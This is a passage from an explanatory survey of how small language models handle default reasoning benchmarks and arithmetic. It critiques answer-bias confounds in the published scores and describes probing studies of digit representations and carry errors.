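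Thinking mode also did almost equally well on real and imaginary subjects in English, though in Chinese its modern score was 94.5% for real subjects and 90.9% for imaginary ones. Non-thinking mode judged arguments of the same form inconsistently. With the added question and a real subject, it gave the same verdict on all 100 English versions for only one of the 24 forms, compared with 18 in thinking mode.

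This test gives the model no changed rule to follow, so it can't show whether Qwen3-8B would switch conventions on request. It does show that a score can depend on a choice the tester leaves unstated. Turning thinking on lowers Qwen3-8B's score under the traditional key but greatly raises it under the modern key. The question about empty terms also moved its modern score in thinking mode by about 10 points. A tester who wants to measure deduction should therefore state in the prompt whether "all" implies "some".

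## Inference from general rules that have exceptions

Default reasoning draws conclusions from general rules that have exceptions. Birds generally fly, and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety presumably flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion, though birds still generally fly and Tweety is still a bird. The rule about shops in Arden is also a default rule, whereas the rules in the syllogism about unicorns have no exceptions.

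### Monotonic and non-monotonic inference

Ordinary deduction is monotonic, which means that adding premises never cancels a conclusion. If all birds have feathers and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety has feathers, and learning that Tweety is a penguin does not change that. Default reasoning is non-monotonic because a new premise can cancel a conclusion that was reasonable before.

Under the penguin principle, when two rules conflict, the one about the narrower group applies. For example, if birds fly, penguins don't, and all penguins are birds, then a penguin called Tweety doesn't fly.

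In the Nixon diamond, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The two rules conflict, neither is more specific, and nothing else gives one priority over the other, so a careful reasoner concludes neither that Nixon was a pacifist nor that he wasn't.

An exception to a rule can also be irrelevant to the case in question. Suppose heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are both heavy, and A is not on the table. Block A is an exception to the rule, but we can still expect B to be on the table.

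"Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement without a word such as "all" or "most". Exceptions don't make a generic false, and you can't tell whether one is true just by counting cases. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though few ticks do, and reject "Canadians are right-handed", though most Canadians are. A model that reads "birds fly" as "all birds fly" will reason badly about exceptions.

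### Twenty patterns and their answer key

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, plus a negative version of one of them. For each pattern, they wrote one question by hand and generated 19 more with Claude 2, which they edited where necessary. Each pattern also had a matching set of 20 questions with invented words. In one of these, the model is told that zarpies live in the ocean and that Sue is a zarpie, and must say whether we can reasonably infer that Sue lives in the ocean. In the main condition, the models used greedy decoding and answered only "yes" or "no".

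The main score covers the 15 patterns the researchers consider uncontroversial. The table gives an example of each, with the answer that experts in the field accept.

| Pattern | Premises | Can we infer that... | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible modus ponens | Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies? | yes |
| Defeasible modus tollens | Adults have driving licences. Mary has none. | Mary isn't an adult? | yes |
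| Defeated rule | Birds fly. Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly. | Tweety flies? | no |
| Nixon diamond | Quakers are pacifists. Republicans aren't. Nixon is both. | Nixon is a pacifist? | no |
| Penguin principle | Birds fly. Penguins don't. All penguins are birds. Tweety is a penguin. | Tweety doesn't fly? | yes |
| Transitivity | Sparrows are birds. Birds fly. | Sparrows fly? | yes |
| Narrower group | Birds fly. | White birds fly? | yes |
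| Independence | Dogs are hairy. Dogs have four legs. Fido is a three-legged dog. | Fido is hairy? | yes |
| Basic default | Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy. A isn't on the table. | B is on the table? | yes |
| Irrelevant information | The same, and B is red. | B is on the table? | yes |
| Possible exception | Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy. A may be an exception. | B is on the table? | yes |
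| Irrelevant fact | Birds fly. Tweety is a bird and a sparrow. | Tweety flies? | yes |
| Irrelevant rule | Birds fly. Whales swim. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies? | yes |
| Separate groups | Quakers are pacifists. Republicans aren't. | Quakers who aren't Republicans are pacifists? | yes |
| Overlapping groups | Quakers are pacifists. Republicans aren't. | Quakers who are Republicans are pacifists? | no |

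The other six patterns include longer hierarchies of rules and an extended Nixon diamond. In the diamond, Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically active, so Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, seems to be politically active whichever rule applies to him.

### Scores of the small models

The table shows the smaller models' accuracy on the 15 patterns with direct answers, with four solved examples in the prompt, and with chain of thought.

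| Model | Direct answer | Four examples | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7% | 95.0% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 80.1% | 83.6% | 75.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.5% | 71.1% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 79.9% | 53.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 19.9% | 20.8% | 58.0% |

All six models date from 2023 or 2024. With direct answers, Claude 3 Opus scored highest at 96.5%, and Gemma 2 9B was the only open-weight model above 90%. Size seems to matter little, since Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 86.9% to 85.0%. The Llama comparison is not fair, though, because Kirkpatrick and Sterken ran Llama 3.1 70B and two other large models with 3-bit weights, and most other open-weight models with 6-bit weights. The coarser rounding could easily explain the gap of under two points.

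### What a model that always says "yes" would score

Kirkpatrick and Sterken give 50% as the score for guessing, which is right for a model that picks "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability. But the correct answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so with equal numbers of questions per pattern, a model that always answers "yes" scores 80%, and one that always answers "no" scores 20%.

Each of the 28 published scores matches, to within a hundredth of a point, a whole number of right answers out of 602. This is very close to the expected total of 600 questions from the ordinary and invented-word versions of the 15 patterns. The three patterns with the answer "no" contribute 3 × 20 × 2 = 120 questions, so a model that always says "no" would score 120/602, or 19.93%, and one that always says "yes" would score 482/602, or 80.07%. Those are exactly the published scores of Code Llama 7B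 and Phi-2.

The simplest explanation is that these two models gave the same answer to every question, but other mixtures of answers give the same totals. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also say the Code Llama models as a group do well on defeasible modus tollens. A model that always answers "no" would fail that task completely, though their description may be based on the two larger models.

About 80% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that says "yes" at a rate q regardless of the question scores about 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. Such a model would match Mistral 7B's 58.5% by saying "yes" to a random 64% of the questions, and Llama 2 7B's 51.2% by saying "yes" to 52%. These two models may have some skill on particular patterns, but their total scores provide no evidence of it.

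Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B scored above the 80% line. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on "yes" and "no" questions, which is 50% for any model that always gives the same answer. Kirkpatrick and Sterken don't report it, but its possible range can be calculated from each model's total errors. Gemma 2 9B made 44 errors. Its balanced accuracy is 82% if they were all on "no" questions, where it would have got 76 of 120 right, and 95% if they were all on "yes" questions. Llama 3.1 8B made 79 errors, so its balanced accuracy is between 67% and 92%. Both models must be able to tell the cases apart to some extent, but Llama 3.1 8B may have missed two thirds of the questions where the rule should not apply.

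Solved examples can raise a model's score by making it answer "yes" more often. At least three of the four examples in the prompt have that answer. With them, Llama 2 7B rose from 51.2% to 79.9%, which is 481 right answers, one fewer than always answering "yes" would give. A shift towards "yes" explains this model's gain at least as well as Kirkpatrick and Sterken's suggestion that examples help weaker models by clarifying what default reasoning is.

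The invented words were a good precaution, since a model could answer a question about real birds from memory. The models' rates of answering "yes" to the ordinary and invented versions had an average correlation of 0.95, so the wording of the premises mattered much more than whether the animals exist. But a fixed answering habit would affect questions about sparrows and zarpies alike, so the correlation can't show that the models applied the rules correctly.

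The models' ranking on the basic-default pattern hardly changed when "defeasibly infer" became "defeasibly conclude". But when the question became a single long "if" sentence ending in "is it reasonable to conclude", the new scores had almost no correlation with the original ones (−0.05). Premise order also affected Mistral 7B, which scored below 50% on defeasible modus tollens when the general rule came first, and better when the fact about the individual came first.

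### Why written working often lowered the scores

Chain of thought mostly helped on the word problems and sums in earlier sections, but here it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score by 11.8 points, Llama 3.1 8B's by 15.6 and Mistral 7B's by 22.1. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% with direct answers, the average loss was 11.1 points. Excluding three older models that lost between 33 and 42 points each (Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and Yi 34B), the average loss was 5.6 points.

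Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three larger models and found four common errors. The models treated generics as universal statements, applied deductive standards, relied on frequencies, or reasoned soundly but drew a conclusion that didn't fit the reasoning. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to decide whether Henry the hummingbird drinks nectar, given that hummingbirds do and that another hummingbird, Frank, doesn't. It wrote that Henry probably does, noted that the conclusion could be false, and answered "no". Another printed example is not an error. GPT-4 was told that snerfs are happy and quandles aren't, and it declined to infer that snerfs who are also quandles are happy, which matches the answer key.

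They suggest that written working leads to overthinking or exposes gaps in the models' grasp of the concepts. The Henry example suggests a more specific cause. Writing out reasons gives a model the chance to notice that the conclusion isn't guaranteed, and if it takes "infer" to mean "prove", it switches to "no". Four in five of the correct answers are "yes", so this switch lowers accuracy sharply. Llama 2 13B scored 79.9% with direct answers, almost exactly what it would have scored by always answering "yes", and 38.9% with chain of thought, so much of its loss may come from a change in answering habit rather than weaker reasoning. This is less clear for Gemma 2 9B, because its direct answers scored well above what any fixed habit would give.

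### Asking whether the conclusion follows deductively

A second experiment gives better evidence about how models read generics. For eight patterns, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked the question in three ways. The first was the usual one. The second asked whether the conclusion follows deductively, and the answer should be "no", because Tweety may not fly even though birds do. The third put "all" in front of the rule, which makes the deduction valid.

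Four of the eight patterns are poor tests when the general rule uses "all". If all dogs have tails and the dog Chuck has none, the premises contradict each other, and it is unclear what a model should conclude about another dog. The defeated-rule and irrelevant-information patterns also contain contradictions, and the pattern where the text calls something a possible exception nearly does. The models scored between 7% and 38% on the "all" versions of these four patterns.

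The table covers the other four patterns. It converts the average scores of all 28 models into the share of "yes" answers.

| Pattern | "Birds fly", reasonable inference? | "Birds fly", deductive? | "All birds fly", deductive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible modus ponens | 80.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Defeasible modus tollens | 80.3% | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| Irrelevant rule | 73.0% | 69.9% | 65.4% |
| Irrelevant fact | 75.8% | 68.8% | 67.7% |
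| Right answer | yes | no | yes |

The values in the last two columns should be far apart, but they are nearly equal. On average, the models did not distinguish "birds fly" from "all birds fly", and they hardly distinguished reasonable inference from deduction. This is the strongest result in the study, because a model that habitually answers "yes" can't score well on both kinds of question.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also point to negative correlations between scores on the first two versions, which they acknowledge could come from a tendency to say "yes". A model that says "yes" more often than others gains on the first version and loses on the second, whatever it understands about generics. The one positive correlation (0.90) was for the defeated rule, where the right answer is "no" in both versions. The averages include commercial and large models as well as small ones, so Gemma 2 9B may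 have done better than the table suggests.

### Irrelevant examples that change an answer

In an earlier study, *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) asked models about the rule itself. They first had each model accept a generic such as "birds fly", then asked again after adding an exception ("penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("owls fly") or an unrelated sentence ("hoes can be used to cut grass"). Four of the seven models were versions of Mistral 7B (Mistral's own Instruct model, Zephyr, Starling and OpenHermes). All seven are from 2023, so the results are out of date.

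One set of items used real generics and the other used abstract ones such as "birds have property P". The researchers kept only real generics that a model had accepted, so agreement started at 100%. Adding unrelated sentences lowered it to below 50% for Mistral and Zephyr on the real generics, and below 20% for Zephyr and Starling on the abstract ones. Even supporting examples lowered agreement for every model. OpenHermes was the most stable, staying above 85% on both sets after unrelated sentences.

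As with the reworded word problems, some of this loss could be chance, because agreement could only fall from 100%. In the researchers' appendix, agreement with generics that a model had at first rejected rose after an unrelated sentence and, for some models, after an exception. Extra sentences therefore seem to change answers in both directions. Repeating the question isn't the whole cause, because agreement also fell when the example and the question came in a single message with no earlier answer.

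Exceptions significantly reduced every model's agreement with the general rules, which Leidinger and colleagues describe as in line with human non-monotonic reasoning. But by their own account, people still believe that birds fly after hearing about penguins, whereas a classical reasoner would reject the rule. A model that gives up "birds fly" because of penguins is treating it as "all birds fly", which is consistent with the results on the deduction questions a year later.

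### Whether new evidence strengthens or weakens a conclusion

*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) asks models whether a new fact makes a conclusion more likely, makes it less likely or leaves it unaffected, three cases that a yes-or-no question can't distinguish. The dataset has 94,671 items built from 8,726 generics about animals. A typical item states that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox is a cat, concludes that Wumoxes sleep in trees, and then adds a new fact for the model to judge.

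The table shows the accuracy of three 7B-class models on each of the five patterns, averaged over three prompts. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that involves no reasoning and answers "less likely" if the last sentence contains a negation and "more likely" otherwise.

| Added information | Expected answer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Negation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
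| Leopards are cats. Leopards sleep in trees. | more likely | 86.7% | 99.9% | 62.8% | 100% |
| Koalas are not cats. Koalas sleep in trees. | more likely | 3.8% | 93.6% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Cheetahs are cats. Cheetahs do not sleep in trees. | less likely | 27.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Dogs are not cats. Dogs do not sleep in trees. | no impact | 98.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Cats sleep in beds. | no impact | 79.4% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0% |
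| All items | | 55.0% | 89.0% | 67.5% | 91.1% |

The last row also includes items in which the Wumox is itself a leopard or a cheetah. Only 9% of all items have the answer "no impact", so a model that never gives that answer can still reach 91% accuracy. Allaway and McKeown therefore also report macro F1, the average of a score computed for each of the three answers. Each score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of items with that correct answer that it gets right. The best models reached about 0.64.

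The negation rule also scores 0.64. Llama 3 8B, which leads on this measure at 0.635, has almost the same profile as the rule, with near-perfect scores on support and counter-evidence and near-zero scores on irrelevant information. The model may well be reasoning about kinds of animals, but this test can't distinguish that from checking for the words "do not". A few hundred supporting items phrased as negations would help tell the two apart, for example cats that do not like water and leopards that do not like water.

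Prompt wording again had a large effect. Two of the prompts offered "more likely" and "less likely" as answers, and the third offered "strengthens" and "weakens". Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.1% and 82.8% with the first two but 38.5% with the third, because it almost never answered "strengthens". Its score on the leopard items fell from over 90% to zero. Its lower average in the table therefore mostly reflects one prompt. Llama 3 8B scored between 88% and 90% with all three. One of the prompts included "Lets think step by step", but the models could write at most ten tokens, so the study doesn't test chain of thought.

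Larger models did not do better. GPT-4o scored 41.4% on a small subset, mostly because it answered "no impact" where the answer key had "more likely". Its answer is defensible, because if cats sleep in trees and a Wumox is a cat, it already follows that a Wumox sleeps in trees, and a leopard that does so too adds little support.

### Changing beliefs over a conversation

Both of these datasets have a fixed set of items, with at most one new fact in each. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) introduces a program that generates whole conversations, extending the approach of the ReCogLab generator for relation problems. Each conversation starts with some rules and a question, then reveals one fact at a time and repeats the question. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". For chains of default rules, it must also say whether the latest fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened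 it or had no effect. All the names are invented words, and a program works out the right answer after every turn by applying the rules, with more specific rules overriding more general ones.

The main set has 900 conversations with 18,390 answers to score. Some use chains of default rules, such as "red objects are generally cubic" and "cubic objects are generally heavy". Others use trees of categories, in which subtypes inherit a property from a general kind unless something blocks it.

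Llama 3.1 8B is the only 7B-class model in the study. Google's Gemma 4 E4B is smaller and Gemma 4 12B somewhat larger, and both are from 2026. The table gives each model's average accuracy, then its accuracy after a "yes" to the previous question, with separate figures for new facts that support the conclusion and new facts that undermine it. The last column shows how often a fact about an unrelated branch of an easy family tree led the model to change its answer to a wrong one.

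| Model | Average | Rules: support | Rules: undermine | Trees: support | Trees: undermine | Wrong change after irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% | 77.3% | 54.9% | 73.8% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47.0% | 97.8% | 38.1% | 74.1% | 41.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.3% | 95.0% | 86.8% | 85.4% | 67.5% | 1.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B had little success on the hard conversations, scoring between 29% and 44% when random choice among three answers would score 33%. In the easy trees, more than a third of the irrelevant facts led it to a wrong answer, much as unrelated sentences had disrupted the older models' answers. Gemma 4 12B almost never made this mistake, a large improvement for a model not much bigger than the 7B class. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of two more years of development from that of the extra parameters.

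Gemma 4 E4B's low figure in the last column is less impressive than it looks. The model was right on only 45% of the turns with irrelevant facts, so it mostly kept wrong answers it had already given.

Sadhu and colleagues call the difference between the support and undermine columns confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that agrees with a belief and resist evidence against it. A model that just repeats its earlier "yes" would show the same difference, because that answer is still right after a supporting fact but wrong after an undermining one. So would a model with a general preference for "yes". Turns in which a model has answered "no" and is then given a fact that restores the conclusion would help separate inertia from a preference for "yes", but the analysis leaves them out.

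The program also marks "no" as correct in some cases where "unknown" seems at least as good an answer. Suppose that red objects are generally cubic, cubic objects are generally heavy, and a certain red object is not cubic. The program counts the conclusion that this object is heavy as defeated, so it marks "no" as correct. But we have only lost our reason to think the object heavy, and nothing suggests that it is light.

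The results of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini suggest that this matters. On the chains of rules, it was right on only 20% of the turns where a new fact undermined a "yes", although it correctly labelled 95% of those facts as weakening. Yet it ended on its original, now wrong, answer in only 2% of the cases where the right answer changed. It must often have changed its answer and still disagreed with the key, most likely by replying "unknown". Llama 3.1 8B said "unknown" so often on these chains that only 68 pairs of turns were left for the statistical test of its bias. The researchers treat "unknown" as evasion, but it may be a sound answer to some items.

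Longer reasoning helped in this study. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was right on 31% of the undermining turns in the chains of rules with thinking off and 87% with thinking on. The models that lost accuracy through chain of thought in 2025 had mostly been asked to think step by step, and few had been trained for long reasoning as Qwen3 was. No one has yet published Qwen3-8B's scores on Kirkpatrick and Sterken's patterns with thinking off and on, which would show whether the gain extends to the 7B class.

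### When experts and ordinary people disagree

Each item in these tests needs an agreed answer, and even logicians have found agreement hard to reach. In 1989 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz drew up a list of benchmark problems because existing theories differed on which default inferences were correct. Many of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's patterns, including the heavy blocks, come from this tradition, as do the conversation types in DERELAB.

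*Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (Elio and Pelletier, 1993) compared people's answers to default-reasoning problems with the prescribed ones. According to Kirkpatrick and Sterken's summary of this and later work by the same researchers, people often resist a default conclusion about an individual that is known to break another rule. For example, experts hold that a missing leg is no reason to doubt that the three-legged dog Fido is hairy, while many people become more cautious about a dog that is already unusual. Caution can be sensible, since an animal that is odd in one way may be odd in others. "No" is still scored as an error, and the pattern is one of the 15 that Kirkpatrick and Sterken call uncontroversial. They take no position on whether people ought to give the expert answers.

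DEFREASING has a similar problem with its koala items. In its answer key, koalas that sleep in trees count as support for the claim about Wumoxes, because psychologists have found that people consider varied evidence stronger. Allaway and McKeown asked two language researchers to label 390 items, and their labels matched the key 79% of the time on average. When the other animal had an invented name, both researchers answered "no impact" on every item of this kind, so they never matched the key. They also disagreed with the key, and with each other, about exceptions such as moose that have lost their teeth. On the remaining patterns, they matched the key 96% of the time.

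Allaway and McKeown then changed the labels of the disputed items that contain invented names to "no impact" and rescored the same model answers. Llama 3 8B's macro F1 fell from 0.635 to 0.603, and Zephyr 7B took first place with 0.697. Sadhu and colleagues made no comparison with people, so it is still unknown how often human readers would agree with their program about broken chains of rules.

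## Measurements inside the models

The tests described so far mostly score what a model writes. A wrong answer could mean that the model never computed the right one, or that it computed it and then wrote something else. With an open-weight model, researchers can investigate which happened by recording the activations as the model runs. They can also change the activations, as in the swaps between two wordings of a word problem.

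### Reading a value and changing it

For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has worked out B after reading "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3". Building an activation probe takes three steps:

1. Run the model on thousands of such problems and record the list at one token and one layer.
2. Train a small classifier to predict B from the list, without changing the model.
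3. Test the classifier on new problems.

If it does much better than guessing, the activations at that token contain information about B, but the model may not be using that information there.

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country that a given city is in, without writing the country. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier identified the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 on. Replacing all the activations at that token with those from a prompt about a city in another country did not change the answer at layers up to 20. The same replacement at the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, switched the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. The model therefore used the country information at the city's name, but in layers 12 to 20 it did not use the country information that the classifier could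 read at the last token.

A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the activations lack it. Merin wrote sets of prompts that were identical except for one digit in the question, so any difference in the last token's activations had to come from that digit. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe that compared prompts within a set identified the digit 85% of the time on average. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training it on 45,000 questions raised its accuracy only to 52%.

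A probe applied during written working can also detect the word the model is about to write instead of its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles with several candidate answers and read the activations just before the working first named a wrong candidate. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for the candidate about to appear was right 87% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 24% of the time, against 19% for guessing. In Qwen3-8B, tested in thinking mode on multiple-choice knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the candidate about to appear. The model, the task and the probe all changed between the two tests, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

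### Digits as points on circles

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to place each digit of a number on its own circle. A digit t in base b gets the position

circle_b(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

In base 10, the digits are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle, so 9 is next to 0 and 3 is opposite 8. To read 375, one probe per digit finds a point on a circle, and a program converts the three angles into digits.

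After training on 1,800 numbers, the probes got every decimal digit right in 91% of new numbers for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. The number 375 is one token in Llama 3 and three in Mistral, so the pattern isn't just a copy of the tokens. Probes in most other bases stayed below 20%. The exception was base 5, at 67% for Llama 3 and 72% for Mistral, which Levy and Geva don't explain.

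Reading a number from a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, failed almost every time. But neighbouring positions are only 0.18 degrees apart, so even a small error gives the wrong number, and the models may still represent a number's rough size as well as its digits.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and turning one digit's point halfway round at layer 3. Half a turn moves a digit five places, so 7 becomes 2, and if the model relied only on the circles, turning the tens digit should make it answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the hundreds and units digits, and it came close in about half. Editing the number as a position on a line worked in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the low exact rate suggests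 that the model keeps other copies of the number, or that some of the information had already moved to later tokens.

The errors Llama 3 8B makes are consistent with storing numbers digit by digit. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For example, answering 823 instead of 833 gets one digit wrong. A model that stored only an approximate total would more often answer 831 or 834.

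### The noisy quantization model

Digit circles don't explain why a particular digit comes out wrong. Wen, Zhu and colleagues propose in *The Shape of Addition* (2026) that, in addition, the model gets the carry wrong. They call this the noisy quantization model, where "quantization" means rounding a continuous quantity to a whole number, not the use of low-bit weights. They ran their main tests on Qwen3-4B and repeated the central ones on Qwen3-8B.

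A model writes a sum from left to right, so it needs the carry into a column before it has written the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues suppose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ. For the column at position p, counting from the left, this is

Φ_p = r_{p+1}/10 + r_{p+2}/100 + r_{p+3}/1000 + …

where each r is the sum of the digits in one column, before any carry. The true carry is Φ rounded down.

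In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential at the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Adding the last two digits of each number as decimals gives the same result, 0.23 + 0.92 + 0.36 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the model should write 6, the first digit of 651.

In the noisy quantization model, the estimate of Φ contains a random error with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the carry comes out too low when the error is below −δ and too high when it is at least 1 − δ. The chance of a wrong carry is therefore

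P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The table applies this to the hundreds digit of four sums with σ = 0.05.

| Sum | Potential | True carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 392 + 136 = 651 | 1.51 | 1 | below 1 in 10²² |
| 123 + 352 + 135 = 610 | 1.10 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 121 + 350 + 131 = 602 | 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
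| 128 + 335 + 135 = 598 | 0.98 | 0 | 34% |

These short sums only illustrate the formula. The σ of 0.05 comes from sums of three ten-digit numbers, and the noise depends on the task. The fitted σ was 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the chance of a wrong carry is about 4.5% even when the potential lies halfway between two whole numbers.

### How well the model fits addition

Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums, asked for only the number, and cut off each reply at its first wrong digit. The error rate was low when the potential lay between whole numbers and rose steeply near 1 and 2, a shape they compare to a bathtub. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. For Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers, it explained about 70%, and σ was again about 0.05. The first and last digits of the answers did not follow the pattern.

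As predicted, most wrong digits were also off by one, including 657 of the 705 (93%) at the fifth position of Qwen3-4B's answers. In one printed example, the model gave 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 as 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060. At the first wrong digit, the potential is 0.899, so the carry should be 0, but the model wrote 9 instead of 8, as if the carry were 1. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives such an error a probability of about 2%.

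The bathtub shape could also arise if the model looks only one column ahead for carries, as earlier research suggested, so it does not prove that the model estimates a continuous potential. With three numbers, the carry would then be uncertain only when the next column adds up to 8, 9, 18 or 19. The potential in those cases always lies between 0.8 and 1.2 or between 1.8 and 2.2, so the errors would cluster around whole numbers.

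With the fitted noise, the formula also predicts too few errors, though it is better at predicting where they fall. In sums of random numbers, the decimal part of the potential is equally likely to take any value, so the average chance of a wrong carry is about 0.8σ, or 4% per digit, but Qwen3-8B got 6.7% of its digits wrong and Qwen3-4B got 13.7%.

Wen and colleagues also used probes to correct the model as it wrote. One probe reads the digit sum of the current column and another reads the carry potential. If the column sum is 5 and the potential is 1.51, the next digit should be 6, and the program replaces any other digit with 6. When the potential is within 0.1 of a whole number, the program accepts the digit that follows from either carry. The table compares this consistency check with a probe trained to predict the right digit directly.

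| | Qwen3-4B, digits | Qwen3-4B, whole answers | Qwen3-8B, digits | Qwen3-8B, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 86.3% | 28.1% | 93.3% | 56.3% |
| With consistency check | 89.6% | 32.4% | 94.6% | 57.1% |
| With right-digit probe | 89.1% | 30.0% | 95.5% | 64.4% |

The check raised accuracy on whole answers by 4.3 points for the smaller model and by less than one point for Qwen3-8B. Wen and colleagues value it mainly as evidence that the model keeps the right components when it writes the wrong digit, because they see the check as relying on the model's own consistency. It relies only partly on that consistency, since they trained both probes on the correct column sums and potentials.

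A further test on Qwen3-4B supports the claim that carries are the main weakness. When the check used the true carry and the probed column sum, 96.0% of digits were right. With the true column sum and the probed carry, 90.5% were right.

### Multiplication errors

In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues tested whether the same formula describes multiplication, using the five models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters whose accuracy on bare products was given earlier. Carry potentials are much larger in multiplication. When three numbers are added, the potential stays below 3, but in 99 × 99 the tens column adds up to 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, including the 8 carried from the units, so the potential at the hundreds digit is 17.

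The formula did not fit. On Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, the best σ was 0.13 and R² was −1.74, which means the curve predicted the error rates worse than a flat line at their average. Products without carries were still easier than products with many, so carrying matters, but errors did not gather near whole numbers. Bolton and colleagues ran no additions on these models, so part of the difference could come from the models rather than the operation.

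The wrong tens digits instead show the parity pattern described earlier, which is strong in Qwen3.5-2B, weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. About 44% of wrong tens digits would fit this pattern by chance.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% |

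A single circle of ten digits cannot produce this pattern, because neighbours on the circle differ in parity and small errors would turn a 6 into a 5 or a 7. Getting the digit wrong but the parity right requires a separate signal for odd and even, which Bolton and colleagues suggest the Qwen models have. They examined only the answers, and no one has yet tested the idea with probes. For Qwen3.5-2B, 64% of errors in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, as in addition, although only the longest products have those columns.

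### Whether answers come before the written steps

Written working helps on most arithmetic tests, but the steps would not contribute to the answer if the model had already computed it before writing them. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for when each value appears inside the model. Their problems resemble "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", where the model must find B before A. They trained a separate probe for every token, layer and variable, and counted a value as computed once a probe passed 90% accuracy. The table gives the best probe accuracy at any point before the working starts.

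| Model | Sub-answer B | Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.1% | 18.6% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 36.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 26.0% |

While the models wrote out their steps, probes recovered both values almost perfectly in all four models. Kudo and colleagues then swapped in activations from other problems while holding the written text fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, swapping activations in the written steps changed the final answer, but swapping them in the question hardly did. They conclude that the models compute the answers as they write.

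The activation swaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the steps the model is required to write restate every equation. By the time it writes A, those steps contain everything it needs, so the question's activations add little.

Merin's re-test on Qwen2.5-7B addresses this by having the model answer directly, without the steps. Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different sub-answers. If the model carried B forward as a finished value, replacing the activations at every token between B's equation and the last token before the answer should change the result. This replacement produced the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the digit inside the equation. The model apparently goes back to the original digits when it answers. In pairs with different answers, replacing the activations had an effect in 8% of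 cases, so the model may still carry a weak early trace of the answer.

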